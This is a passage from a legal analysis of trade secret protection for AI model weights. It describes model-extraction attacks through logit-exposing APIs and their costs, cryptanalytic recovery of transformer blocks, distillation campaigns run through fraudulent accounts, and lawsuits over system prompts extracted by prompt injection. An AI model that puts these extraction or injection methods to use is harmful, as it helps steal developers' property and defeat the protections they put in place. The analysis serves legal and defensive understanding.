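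An outsider can also use the same scores to work out most of the final layer, but not all of it, because a model with the table *W* × *G* in place of *W* would give identical outputs if its earlier layers made the opposite adjustment to the hidden state. *G* can be any reversible 4,096 by 4,096 table. This leaves about 17 million unknowns, equal to 4% of the layer's 410 million numbers.

### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

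Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were on sale in January 2024, with the company's permission. The API showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these features, the researchers could reconstruct the full set of scores.

The researchers spent $1 to find that a model named ada had a width of 1,024, and $2 to find that another, babbage, had a width of 2,048. They then recovered ada's final layer for $4 and babbage's for $12, with a typical error below 0.001 after allowing for the unknown *G*. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model, finding the width cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct.

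Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers behind it, which contain nonlinear steps that the method cannot undo. The 100,000 by 4,096 layer above has about 410 million parameters, or about 0.6% of a model with 70 billion. With a width of 8,192, which Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had, the layer would make up about 1.2%.

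OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they agreed. But Finlayson and colleagues, who had found the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 and put the cost at under $1,000. They presented the technique as a way for customers to check whether a provider had quietly changed a model. OpenAI would now struggle to claim the width as a secret against anyone, even if it never confirmed the estimate.

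Queries didn't yield anything comparable for the other layers. So a court would have to consider the width, the final layer and the rest of the weights separately.

### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Providers have several defenses, but each has a drawback. Customers use the control over scores to keep a model's answers in a required format, and the displayed probabilities to estimate roughly how confident the model is. A provider can allow either feature but not both in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. It can add random noise to the scores, which makes them somewhat less useful. It can also add decoy dimensions to the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

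Hiding the probabilities is not enough on its own. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, for a model with the dimensions used above, collecting the necessary outputs would cost about $410 if the API showed probabilities and about $16,400 if it did not. The more expensive method still needed control over the scores, so removing that control as well protects the weights much better.

Providers have only partly withdrawn these features. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025) that OpenAI's two text-generation APIs still gave customers enough information to find the probability of any token. *What do your logits know?* (April 2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that show the top 20 scores. It also notes that vLLM, popular software for running models, can show any number of them.

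The evidence for newer OpenAI models comes from customers. In the company forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem before they answer. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported still getting them from both models by switching reasoning off. These reports are several model generations old, so a lawyer should check the settings of the particular API at the relevant date.

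Withdrawing a feature can help preserve a secret that was once easy to obtain. Carlini and colleagues deleted the layers they had extracted from ada and babbage, and OpenAI has since retired both models. If nobody else copied those layers, they may be harder to obtain now than when extracting them cost $4 and $12.

### Attempts to recover more

In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues recovered more of the final layer by using the fact that most models scale each hidden state to a standard length before the last multiplication, which puts all the hidden states on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse in many dimensions, and the shape of the ellipse reveals about half of what the 2024 attack left unknown. The researchers fitted the ellipse closely for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. But the computing time grows with the sixth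 power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much work. They consider the attack infeasible for commercial models with known methods.

A separate group of researchers, many of them cryptographers, treats a network like a cipher and its weights like the key. Their methods first worked on simple networks whose neurons switch on and off at sharp thresholds, because each switch causes a detectable change in the slope of the output. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) recovered at least eight layers of networks trained to classify small images, while earlier attacks had barely managed three. Such attacks typically need the target network to use 64-bit arithmetic, but companies usually run large models at 16 bits or fewer.

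In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied networks using even less information. They saw only the label each network chose, such as "dog" or "cat", and no scores. Their copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The networks had only 16 neurons per layer, and the researchers knew the design and could submit any numbers they liked.

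Large language models are harder to recover because they are transformers, which use a smoother operation called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover the simplest form of attention, which has a single head. Commercial models use many heads side by side, and the paper also shows that queries cannot in general identify their parameters uniquely, since different parameters can produce exactly the same outputs.

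This offers a developer little comfort, because any set of weights that behaves identically would be just as useful to a competitor. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, August 2026) avoided the need to identify the exact weights by recovering one standard representative of all the equivalent sets. Its target model had six attention heads but represented each token with only eight numbers.

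By early December, Zheng, Chen and Dong had recovered a complete transformer block (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). A block combines attention with a second, simpler network, and a large model has dozens of blocks in a row. The largest block they recovered had about 1.05 million parameters and a width of 256. It took roughly 268,000 queries in most number formats, or about one for every four parameters. All 72 test runs succeeded, including those in the 16-bit formats that commercial models use. In those formats, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. Low precision therefore no longer protects a block by itself.

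The setting was still far from a commercial API. The researchers knew the design of the block, fed it lists of numbers in place of words, and saw the 256 numbers it produced. The weights were random, and the block lacked the component that tells a model the order of its tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each of the 80 blocks has roughly 850 million parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest block in the experiment. Zheng and colleagues cite another late-2026 attack that handles several blocks at once, but it works only on small artificial models and with very precise readings of their internal numbers.

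The table compares these results. "Access" means what the attacker could see or control.

| Work | Recovered | Access | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Final layers of two commercial models, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048 | Commercial API with five probabilities and adjustable scores | Typical error below 0.001, apart from the unknown *G* |
| Finlayson and colleagues (2025) | More of the final layer of a 1-million-parameter model | Output probabilities | Close match |
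| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Image classifiers with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels only, with unrestricted numerical inputs | Over 98% agreement; high-precision arithmetic assumed |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | One attention layer, with 6 heads and tokens of 8 numbers | Numerical outputs of the layer | 64-bit arithmetic, almost exact |
| Zheng and colleagues (2026) | One random block of up to 1.05 million parameters | Numerical inputs, and the block's output for the last token | Under 1% error at 16 bits, far less at 32 and 64 |

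A developer that lets customers see a model's internal values, even in shuffled order, gives away much more than one that returns only text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, attacked a system in which a customer and a model owner share the computation and the customer sees these shuffled values. They recovered the weights of two complete language models, GPT-2 and the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70m, for about $1 in queries.

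Models that run on customers' own devices can also leak their weights through power consumption, although that method does not yet scale either. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found that exact recovery of a full network remains an open problem under realistic conditions. In its simulations with realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million measurements.

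A copy can behave like the original model without having the same weights, as happens in distillation. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built copies of small networks that agreed with the originals on about 99% of new inputs, but they stress that such agreement does not identify the parameters. A defendant therefore needs more than a good imitation to show that weights are readily ascertainable.

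### Applying both questions to Model A

Suppose the example developer's Model A has 70 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096. Its API returns the five most likely tokens with their probabilities and lets customers adjust token scores, as OpenAI's did in January 2024.

The weights file as a whole still qualifies as secret. Nobody knows how to calculate it from Model A's answers at any price, so it is not readily ascertainable. Exposing 0.6% of the file does not change this, because the other 99.4% is as secret as before. Rockwell similarly kept its rights in its detailed drawings after it gave customers simpler ones.

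By contrast, a court would probably consider the width readily ascertainable, because a customer could find it for a few hundred dollars with a published method. The final layer is less clear. Extracting it might cost a few thousand dollars, which is trivial for a competitor, but the work takes some expertise and leaves 4% of the layer unknown. The developer would also have trouble showing that the layer has value on its own, because the people who first extracted one saw no immediate use for it. The developer loses little by giving up trade secret claims to both, and it would be unwise to base a lawsuit on either.

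The developer should still change the API. The attack has been public since 2024, so the developer could not call it unforeseeable, and leaving the API open to it would weaken the evidence that the developer took reasonable measures to protect everything else. If the developer runs Model A on vLLM or similar software, it should also check how many scores that software sends to customers.

Liability depends on who took what, and how. Under American law, a customer who opens an account honestly and extracts the model's final layer can argue that this was lawful reverse engineering, and the developer's better claim is probably for breach of the API terms, which forbid extraction. In the EU, recital 16 of the Trade Secrets Directive gives the developer a stronger argument that the contractual ban makes the acquisition itself unlawful.

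An engineer who leaves with the whole weights file cannot plausibly say that customers could have worked it out from queries. If the same engineer took only a note of the model's width, that information would probably not be a trade secret, however dishonest the engineer was.

### What result would change the answer

Model A's weights would be at risk if someone could recover a trained model of its size, or an equivalent one, through an ordinary API, with text as input and text or a few probabilities as output. The whole-block result falls short on each of these conditions, including size. A method that didn't need access to internal numbers would matter more than one that only worked on larger models, because a developer can refuse that access but still has to return answers.

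A well-funded company could probably buy enough output to determine a model's weights, but it lacks a method for turning that output into weights. A choice among *K* options carries at most log₂ *K* bits of information, as Biswas and colleagues note, so one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Model A's weights, stored at 16 bits each, take up 1.1 trillion bits. Someone who saw only text would therefore need at least 67 billion tokens to determine the file exactly, unless the weights contain patterns that allow a shorter description. Real answers carry much less information than the maximum, so the true figure would be several times higher.

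If someone found a method for recovering the weights from queries, how much the developer lost would depend on the method's cost. If recovery took a specialist team two years and tens of millions of dollars, the weights would not be readily ascertainable, and the developer could still sue a thief. But a rival that recovered the weights by proper means could use them, subject to any contract, and could end the secret by publishing them. If recovery took only a few thousand dollars and published software, the developer would probably lose trade secret protection against everyone. A court would presumably assess whether the weights were readily ascertainable as of the date of the alleged theft, so a cheap method discovered in 2028 should not excuse someone who stole the file in 2026.

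Developers may get little warning. The largest attention layer in the August attack represented each token with eight numbers, and within four months researchers had recovered a complete block that used 256. Zheng and colleagues also disclose that AI assistants contributed substantially to their work, including the mathematics and code. A legal opinion that relies on the difficulty of extraction should therefore state its date and the API settings it assumes, and the developer should have it reviewed whenever the research or the settings change.

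## Judging mass querying, distillation and broken terms of service

A competitor that cannot work out a model's weights can instead send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Developers who accuse rivals of doing this say the rivals also opened accounts under false names and broke the terms of service. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether such conduct is trade secret misappropriation when nobody has taken the weights. The closest precedent is a dispute over life insurance quotes.

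### Compulife v. Newman

Compulife sells access to a database of life insurance premiums from many insurers. Most of the information is public, but Compulife often gets rates before their release, and some are never published. Agents paid $180 a year or more for software that contained an encrypted copy of the database. Anyone could also get free quotes on a Compulife website, Term4Sale, by entering details such as age, sex and smoking habits. The site did not limit the number of quotes. Compulife added a user agreement only after the events in the lawsuit, according to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024).

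The defendants ran competing quote websites, many of them under the name of a nonexistent National Association of Accredited Insurance Professionals. David Rutstein, its founder, emailed Compulife and led it to believe that he worked for a licensed customer. Compulife sent him the code that connects a website to its quotes, and for several years his sites used a licensee's copy of the database.

The defendants also hired a hacker to scrape Term4Sale, that is, to request its data automatically and record the replies. Her bot requested quotes for every combination of customer details in two zip codes, one in New York and one in Florida. In four days it sent hundreds of thousands of queries and collected more than 43 million quotes, which would have taken people thousands of hours.

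The first trial judge accepted that the database was a trade secret but held that scraping it could not be misappropriation, because anyone could get any of the quotes. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*, Judge Newsom (2020) rejected that reasoning for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. He wrote that no single quote was a secret, but that someone who takes enough of them must at some point have taken the database, because otherwise the law's protection for compilations would mean nothing.

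Newsom also wrote that looking up quotes by hand would hardly ever be improper, but using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount might well be. Compulife had implicitly allowed the world to collect as many quotes "as is humanly possible", and a bot can collect far more. He compared this to the aerial photographs of DuPont's plant, which were improper even though the site was visible from above. He did not decide whether these defendants had taken enough data or whether their method was improper, and sent both questions back to the trial court.

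Compulife won the second trial. The judge granted it an injunction, $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. Writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman*, Judge Brasher (2024) affirmed the trade secret judgment, but his reasons were narrower than Newsom's. He accepted that scraping can be legitimate and that much of the modern internet depends on it. But he considered these defendants' conduct deceptive because they had copied the order of Compulife's code, without which its server would not have answered their bot.

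Brasher's court did not know what share of the database the defendants had taken. The trial judge had estimated that they took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. The court relied instead on evidence that Compulife's revenue had fallen and that fewer customers were starting free trials or subscribing after them. This supported the finding that the defendants had enough of the database to pose a competitive threat to Compulife. A separate copyright claim over the code went back to the trial court, which was still considering it in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (S.D. Fla. 2025).

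*Compulife* is weaker authority for AI developers than its result suggests. The defendants never argued that they had reverse engineered the database, which would be the main defence of anyone accused of distillation, so Newsom did not decide that question. They also seem not to have contested on the first appeal that the database was a secret, and in 2024 the court treated the point as settled because the new evidence did not change it. Newsom warned that offering quotes to the public created a vulnerability, and that Compulife could have lost its protection if that vulnerability was unreasonable.

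### How each side would use the case

A developer would rely mainly on the 2020 opinion. Each answer may be harmless, but millions of them together can contain something that no ordinary customer gets. Developers also usually have better facts than Compulife did, because they require an account, publish terms and often cut off customers whose queries look like distillation. Newsom said that if Compulife had capped the number of quotes per person and the defendants had still taken all the data, they would be liable. The 2024 opinion helps too, because it judged the taking by its effect on competition, and a distilled model may well win customers from the original.

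In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) considers a trade secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law. Ordinary outputs are available to anyone with an account, so they are hard to call secret. *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and copied code, and distillation involves neither. He thinks developers' best argument is that a distiller with many coordinated accounts learns more than an ordinary customer could. But the distiller still receives the kind of answers a legitimate user could get.

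Newsom's reasoning about bots also applies poorly to AI APIs. Compulife built Term4Sale for people to use, so a bot went beyond what the company had invited. An AI developer offers an API so that customers' programs can send queries, and it charges by volume. The developer would have to show that the defendant exceeded some other limit, such as a query cap or a ban on using the answers to train a competing model.

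### What secret the answers contain

The quotes in *Compulife* were pieces of the secret. A premium for a 45-year-old non-smoker in a given zip code comes more or less directly from the database, and anyone who collects every such premium has rebuilt that part of it. A language model's answers are not pieces of its weights in this sense. Determining Model A's weights from text alone would take at least 67 billion tokens, as calculated above. A campaign of 16 million exchanges would yield only 16 billion, even at a generous 1,000 tokens per answer.

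The campaign does transfer some of the model's behaviour. According to Sokhansanj, distillers may now train on question-and-answer pairs or on the reasoning that a model shows before it answers. They may also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, and receive little more than scores. The developer would therefore have to claim the behaviour itself as the secret, but the owners in *Turret Labs* and *Broker Genius* failed when they claimed features that every user could see.

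There is also no obvious way to measure how much a distiller has taken. Compulife's database covered a finite set of combinations, so a court could in principle estimate the percentage taken, but nobody can list every question a language model might answer. The Eleventh Circuit looked at lost sales instead of a percentage, but it had already accepted that the database was a secret. Sales lost to a distilled model cannot show that a secret existed, because the distilled model may simply be a cheaper competitor.

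A claim is much stronger if the distiller gets something that the developer withholds from all its customers. Sokhansanj says the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, records of what an AI agent did, or the probability of each token. He saw no evidence in July 2026 that they had. A developer whose API shows the probabilities of a few likely tokens can hardly call those numbers secret. Hidden reasoning is probably the most valuable of the three, because it shows how a model solves a problem as well as the solution itself. A developer that hides it can identify specific text, show that it kept that text from customers, and explain how the defendant obtained it.

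### Whether a contractual ban makes querying improper

The terms of service of an AI model typically forbid customers from using it to build a competing model. Developers would like a breach of that clause to count as improper means, which would defeat the defence of reverse engineering. But the statutes list breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", not breach of contract in general, and a ban on reverse engineering does not create such a duty, as *Broker Genius* illustrates. If any breach of contract were enough, a company could remove the right to reverse engineer its product by adding a sentence to its terms.

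Rutgers professor Camilla Hrdy also said, in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), that information remains easy to ascertain when a company releases an AI product to the public, even if it bans reverse engineering, and that the information should not really be a trade secret. In the same article, lawyer Fabio Marino expected a defendant with legitimate access to argue that asking the right questions is not misappropriation.

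Developers have a better argument under another part of the definition of misappropriation. A person also misappropriates a secret by using it without consent after acquiring it in circumstances that create "a duty to maintain its secrecy or limit its use". A clause against training competing models seems to create a duty to limit use, even if it does not mention confidentiality. Compulife argued that its licences created such a duty, but the Eleventh Circuit did not need to decide the question. This argument avoids the debate about improper means, but the developer still has to identify a trade secret that the customer used.

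Developers may also struggle to enforce their terms of use under contract law. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that AI developers had suspended some accounts but had not sued anyone for money or an injunction under these terms. They doubt that courts would enforce many such terms. Federal copyright law may override a state contract claim that in effect restricts copying of material nobody owns, and they think clauses against competition are even more doubtful than clauses against harmful uses. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, because private terms can deter honest research and create something close to a copyright where the law provides none.

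A developer without terms of service can still win, as Compulife did without a user agreement on its website. Newsom cited a 2003 Virginia ruling that bot access could be improper even though the owner had posted no restrictions. Terms are therefore useful evidence of what the developer allowed, but a court could rule either way with or without them.

### Whether false accounts count as misrepresentation

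Misrepresentation is on the statutory list of improper means. In *Compulife*, Rutstein got the code by giving a false impression of whom he worked for, then argued that Compulife should have checked. Brasher answered that Compulife had reasonably believed him, and that its encryption and licensing still counted despite his deception. Likewise, a developer should not lose its rights just because it failed to spot a false account.

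A false name matters less if the developer sells to anyone with a credit card, because an honest customer would have got the same access. It matters more if the developer would have refused an honest application, for instance because it does not serve the customer's country or had already closed the customer's accounts. It also matters if the customer opened hundreds of accounts to get round a limit on each one. The developer can then say that the lies got the customer more answers than the company would knowingly have sold to anyone, which brings the case closer to *Compulife*.

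If a model's ordinary answers are not secret, a distiller who lied to get them is liable at most for something other than trade secret misappropriation, such as fraud, breach of contract or computer misuse. False accounts strengthen a trade secret claim most when the claim covers hidden material.

### The OpenEvidence suits

If its allegations are true, OpenEvidence, a medical AI company that claims its system prompt as a trade secret, had a stronger case than a developer complaining about ordinary answers, because it limited access to medical professionals and did not show them its prompt. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, unfair competition, and violations of the main federal anti-hacking statute and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (*Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, 2025). It alleged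 that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, and made dozens of prompt injection attacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). In June OpenEvidence brought similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health.

Several experts interviewed by Bloomberg Law thought the stolen credentials were the strongest part of the case and the prompts the weakest. James Grimmelmann of Cornell called getting a model to reveal its system prompt "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". He described the prompts as a thin layer of instructions on top of an existing model, and thought the company had exaggerated the damage. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University was more open to the claim. He expected a court to eventually find that a developer had done enough to protect its secrets, even though a clever user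 could still get past its defences.

No court seems to have reached those questions in any of the three suits. OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway on October 23, 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway. The withdrawal was without prejudice, which leaves a plaintiff free to sue again, and OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence told a California court eight days later that it had settled with Veracity, on terms that were not immediately available.

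The Doximity case lasted longer and became more hostile. In September 2025, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss it, saying that OpenEvidence was using the courts to stifle competition. By November, two rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity then settled, as Hughes reported on October 20, 2026, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

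The suits therefore set no precedent on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret or whether prompt injection is improper. A developer that brings a similar claim may also have to defend its own conduct, and its competitor will probably argue that the lawsuit is anticompetitive.

### The alleged distillation campaigns

Distillation is common in the industry. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The allegations against Chinese laboratories concern the scale of their distillation and how they got access. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three of them had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj attributes 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and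 13 million to MiniMax. Another alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts.

These figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account in the first case and 1,150 in the second. Either number would be normal for a busy customer over a few months, which helps explain how such accounts might escape notice. The defendant could also argue that each account may have done only what a person could do by hand.

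The averages show little else. They do not include a time period, and 670 exchanges in an hour would point to a program, whereas 670 in a year is fewer than two a day. They also do not show how the traffic was spread across accounts. If 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts had sent all 16 million queries, each would have sent 16,000, and the average across all the accounts would still be about 670. Nor do they show whether the queries were designed to train a model. Twenty million requests to translate emails would be much less useful to a competitor than one million carefully chosen programming problems.

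A court applying *Compulife* would probably look at the total for each defendant instead, because the judges there counted everything the group had taken together. The developer would then have to prove that one company controlled the accounts, using evidence such as shared payment details, matching prompts and coordinated timing. The headline total of 16 million exchanges is also less useful in court than in public debate, because it combines three separate companies, with MiniMax accounting for about four fifths. Anthropic could not hold DeepSeek liable for MiniMax's queries without evidence that the two had worked together.

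Sokhansanj also points out that DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, yet its models are among the strongest in China, which suggests that distilling Claude may not have contributed much to them. This is only suggestive, because DeepSeek could have learned a good deal from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges or used other American models. But a developer claiming damages would have to respond to the argument by showing what its model's answers had added to the rival's model.

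### Claims other than trade secrecy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Developers once hoped that breaking a website's terms would count as a violation, but the Supreme Court made that much harder to argue in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to search, but not for that purpose. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the statute concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why he enters them. A customer who uses an ordinary account to gather training data is in much the same position.

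Sokhansanj thinks the CFAA could apply, however, when a developer has cut off a distiller and the distiller returns through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who had used other people's details to get through the authentication step on a public state website. The allegations against Pathway resemble that case quite closely. Developers should record when and why they closed an account, because the claim depends on proving that the defendant came back after being refused.

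*Compulife* offers little guidance on these alternatives. The company sued under a Florida anti-hacking law but lost that claim because anyone could use Term4Sale without passing a technological barrier. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Compulife brought no claims under the CFAA or for trespass or unjust enrichment.

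Chinese law may offer a claim that does not depend on secrecy. In *Douyin v. Yiruike* (2025), the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected the structure and parameters of a model that gives people a comic-book appearance, relying on the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law instead of trade secret law. But the two models in dispute had much the same structure and parameters. A distilled model has its own weights, so the ruling would help more against someone who copied a model file than against someone who collected a model's answers to train another.

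| Claim | What the developer must show | Main difficulty in a distillation case |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret misappropriation | A secret, and improper means or a broken duty | Every customer can get the answers |
| Breach of contract | Enforceable terms that the defendant accepted | Identifying the real customer, and the risk that copyright law overrides the terms |
| CFAA | Access past a barrier | An ordinary account is authorized until the developer closes it |
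| Unfair competition in China | In *Douyin*, use of a model's structure and parameters | A distilled model has different parameters |

American policymakers have treated the matter as a national security issue. A White House memorandum of April 2026 warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. Michael Kratsios, the official responsible for science and technology policy, also called legitimate distillation a vital part of producing open models. That same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which proposes sanctions, but committee approval does not change the law. A bipartisan bill followed in October and a House report on November 20, so anyone advising a developer will need to check the current status of the legislation.

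Sokhansanj supports the parts of this agenda that deal with access, such as letting laboratories share information about fraudulent accounts without breaching antitrust law. He opposes defining distillation as trade secret theft in the criminal and sanctions statutes, because he expects the definition to spread into private lawsuits. Developers could then control what others learn from their models' behaviour, even though they trained those models on other people's work. This objection is persuasive for private claims. Congress could avoid the problem by sanctioning fraudulent access directly, without deciding whether a model's answers are secret.

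### Model A and a buyer of a distilled model

Suppose a rival opens 500 accounts for Model A under invented company names. Over three months it collects 5 million answers, trains a smaller model on them and sells it to a hospital group.

The example developer would probably lose a trade secret claim over the answers, because it sells the same kind of answer to everyone. Its contract claim is also uncertain. The API terms prohibit extraction, but the rival will say that it recovered no weights or training data and only learned from answers it had paid for. A clause that expressly forbids training other models on the answers would remove that argument, though Henderson and Lemley question whether courts would enforce it. If the developer had already closed the rival's accounts once, its best claim would probably be under the CFAA. If the rival had also gotten Model A to reveal its system prompt,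 the developer would at least have something specific to claim as a trade secret.

The sale does not endanger the secrecy of Model A's weights. Even if the rival published its model's weights, they would be different numbers, and nobody currently knows how to calculate Model A's weights from them.

The hospital group has not accepted the developer's terms, so it cannot have broken them. It could be liable under trade secret law only if it used a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. A letter from the developer describing the false accounts might give it that knowledge, but the developer would still have to prove that the distilled model contains a secret and that the hospital group uses it.

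Courts disagree somewhat about what counts as use of a trade secret. In *Compulife*, the Eleventh Circuit defined it broadly as any exploitation likely to injure the owner or enrich the defendant. A California appeals court took a narrower view in *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010). Intel had bought software that allegedly contained another company's secret source code, but had only the executable program and never saw the code. The court held that running the program did not use the secret, and compared Intel to a person who eats a pie without knowing the recipe. A hospital group that asks a distilled model clinical questions seems to be in the same position.

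A company that resells the distilled model, or uses it to train others, takes more risk. In the EU, the Trade Secrets Directive also prohibits producing, selling or importing goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully used secret, if the company knew or should have known about the unlawful use. It is uncertain whether a model supplied as a download or online service counts as "goods". A reseller should ask the rival in writing where its training data came from and insist on an indemnity. The indemnity would be worth having even if no trade secret claim succeeds, because sanctions or a CFAA case against the rival could leave the reseller without a supplier.

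## Judging voluntary release of the weights

A developer that lets anyone download its weights gives up trade secret protection for them, even if it attaches a restrictive licence. The licence can restrict those who accept it, but it cannot make widely available information secret again. Many releases stop short of an open download, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) coined the term "open spectrum AI" because systems are free and public to different degrees. Trade secret protection depends mostly on whether everyone who receives the weights has a duty to keep them secret.

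### Why publication ends secrecy

The Supreme Court stated the rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency disclose much of this data and consider it when reviewing rivals' applications. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

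The Court agreed that a trade secret is property, but owners lose their right to it if they publish the secret or disclose it to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". Justice Blackmun added that this is true even if the information stays useful to the owner, because the value of the right lies in having exclusive access. The weights of an open-weight model are therefore not a trade secret, even if the developer profits from the model for years by selling hosting or support.

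*Arkeyo, LLC v. Cummins Allison Corporation* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, applied the rule to a software download. Arkeyo wrote software for Cummins's coin-counting machines and resold the machines to Metro Bank in Britain, with nondisclosure agreements covering both companies. In January 2016 Arkeyo told Cummins that it had put the software on its website, where it stayed for fifteen months. The page did not appear in search results, but it had no password and its address ended in "new_software". Arkeyo later accused Cummins of misappropriating the software, and Judge Anita Brody denied its request for a preliminary injunction.

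Arkeyo argued that most of the download was executable code, which computers can read and people cannot. Brody replied that a free program could turn it back into source code, which she compared to translating French into English. Arkeyo also said that only three of its people knew how to install the software, but the download included the instructions. The nondisclosure agreements did not help Arkeyo either, because people who had never signed one could get the file. Brody did not require proof that anyone besides Cummins had downloaded it.

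Published weights are an even clearer case of disclosure, since a competitor can run them without translating anything. But Brody also faulted Arkeyo for not requiring visitors to accept terms of use, so an open-weight developer might argue that its licence distinguishes its case.

That argument would probably fail, because open-weight licences typically restrict use and do not require secrecy. Among the licences Henderson and Lemley quote, Meta's Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models, and Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium prohibits using it to create or improve other foundational models. Many open licences also require users to share modified versions on the same terms, which is the opposite of a duty of confidence. EU law should lead to the same result, because a file that anyone can download is readily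 accessible to competitors.

### What the licence can still do

A developer that has published its weights can still try to enforce the licence, but the licence may give it few enforceable rights. Open-source licences normally rely on copyright, with the owner allowing otherwise illegal copying on certain conditions. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a person who gets a copy from a friend or another website needs no permission. The licence may still be a contract with the people who accepted it, but there are the same doubts about enforcing it as there are for API terms.

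Developers have not tested the point much. Nearly all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users have made them anyway. As of 2024, no model developer had sued those users. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models, but that was a public enforcement action.

California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licences. According to Henderson and Lemley, companies that license their generative models must require licensees to keep the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If a company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation may make further use a breach, but it does not retrieve copies of the weights or restore secrecy.

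China may be more favourable to developers on this point. The ruling in *Douyin v. Yiruike* did not rely on secrecy, so a similar claim might survive publication of the weights. A defendant would presumably argue, however, that the developer had invited everyone to copy the model.

### Click-through approval and signed access

Some developers require people to fill in a form or accept terms before downloading the weights. If the developer approves nearly everyone, the weights are effectively as open as an ungated download, though the developer has a better record of who accepted the licence. Terms without a secrecy clause are as weak a protection as those in *Broker Genius*. Holland & Knight (2018) explained that those terms left users free to describe the software's "function, structure, and appearance" to others.

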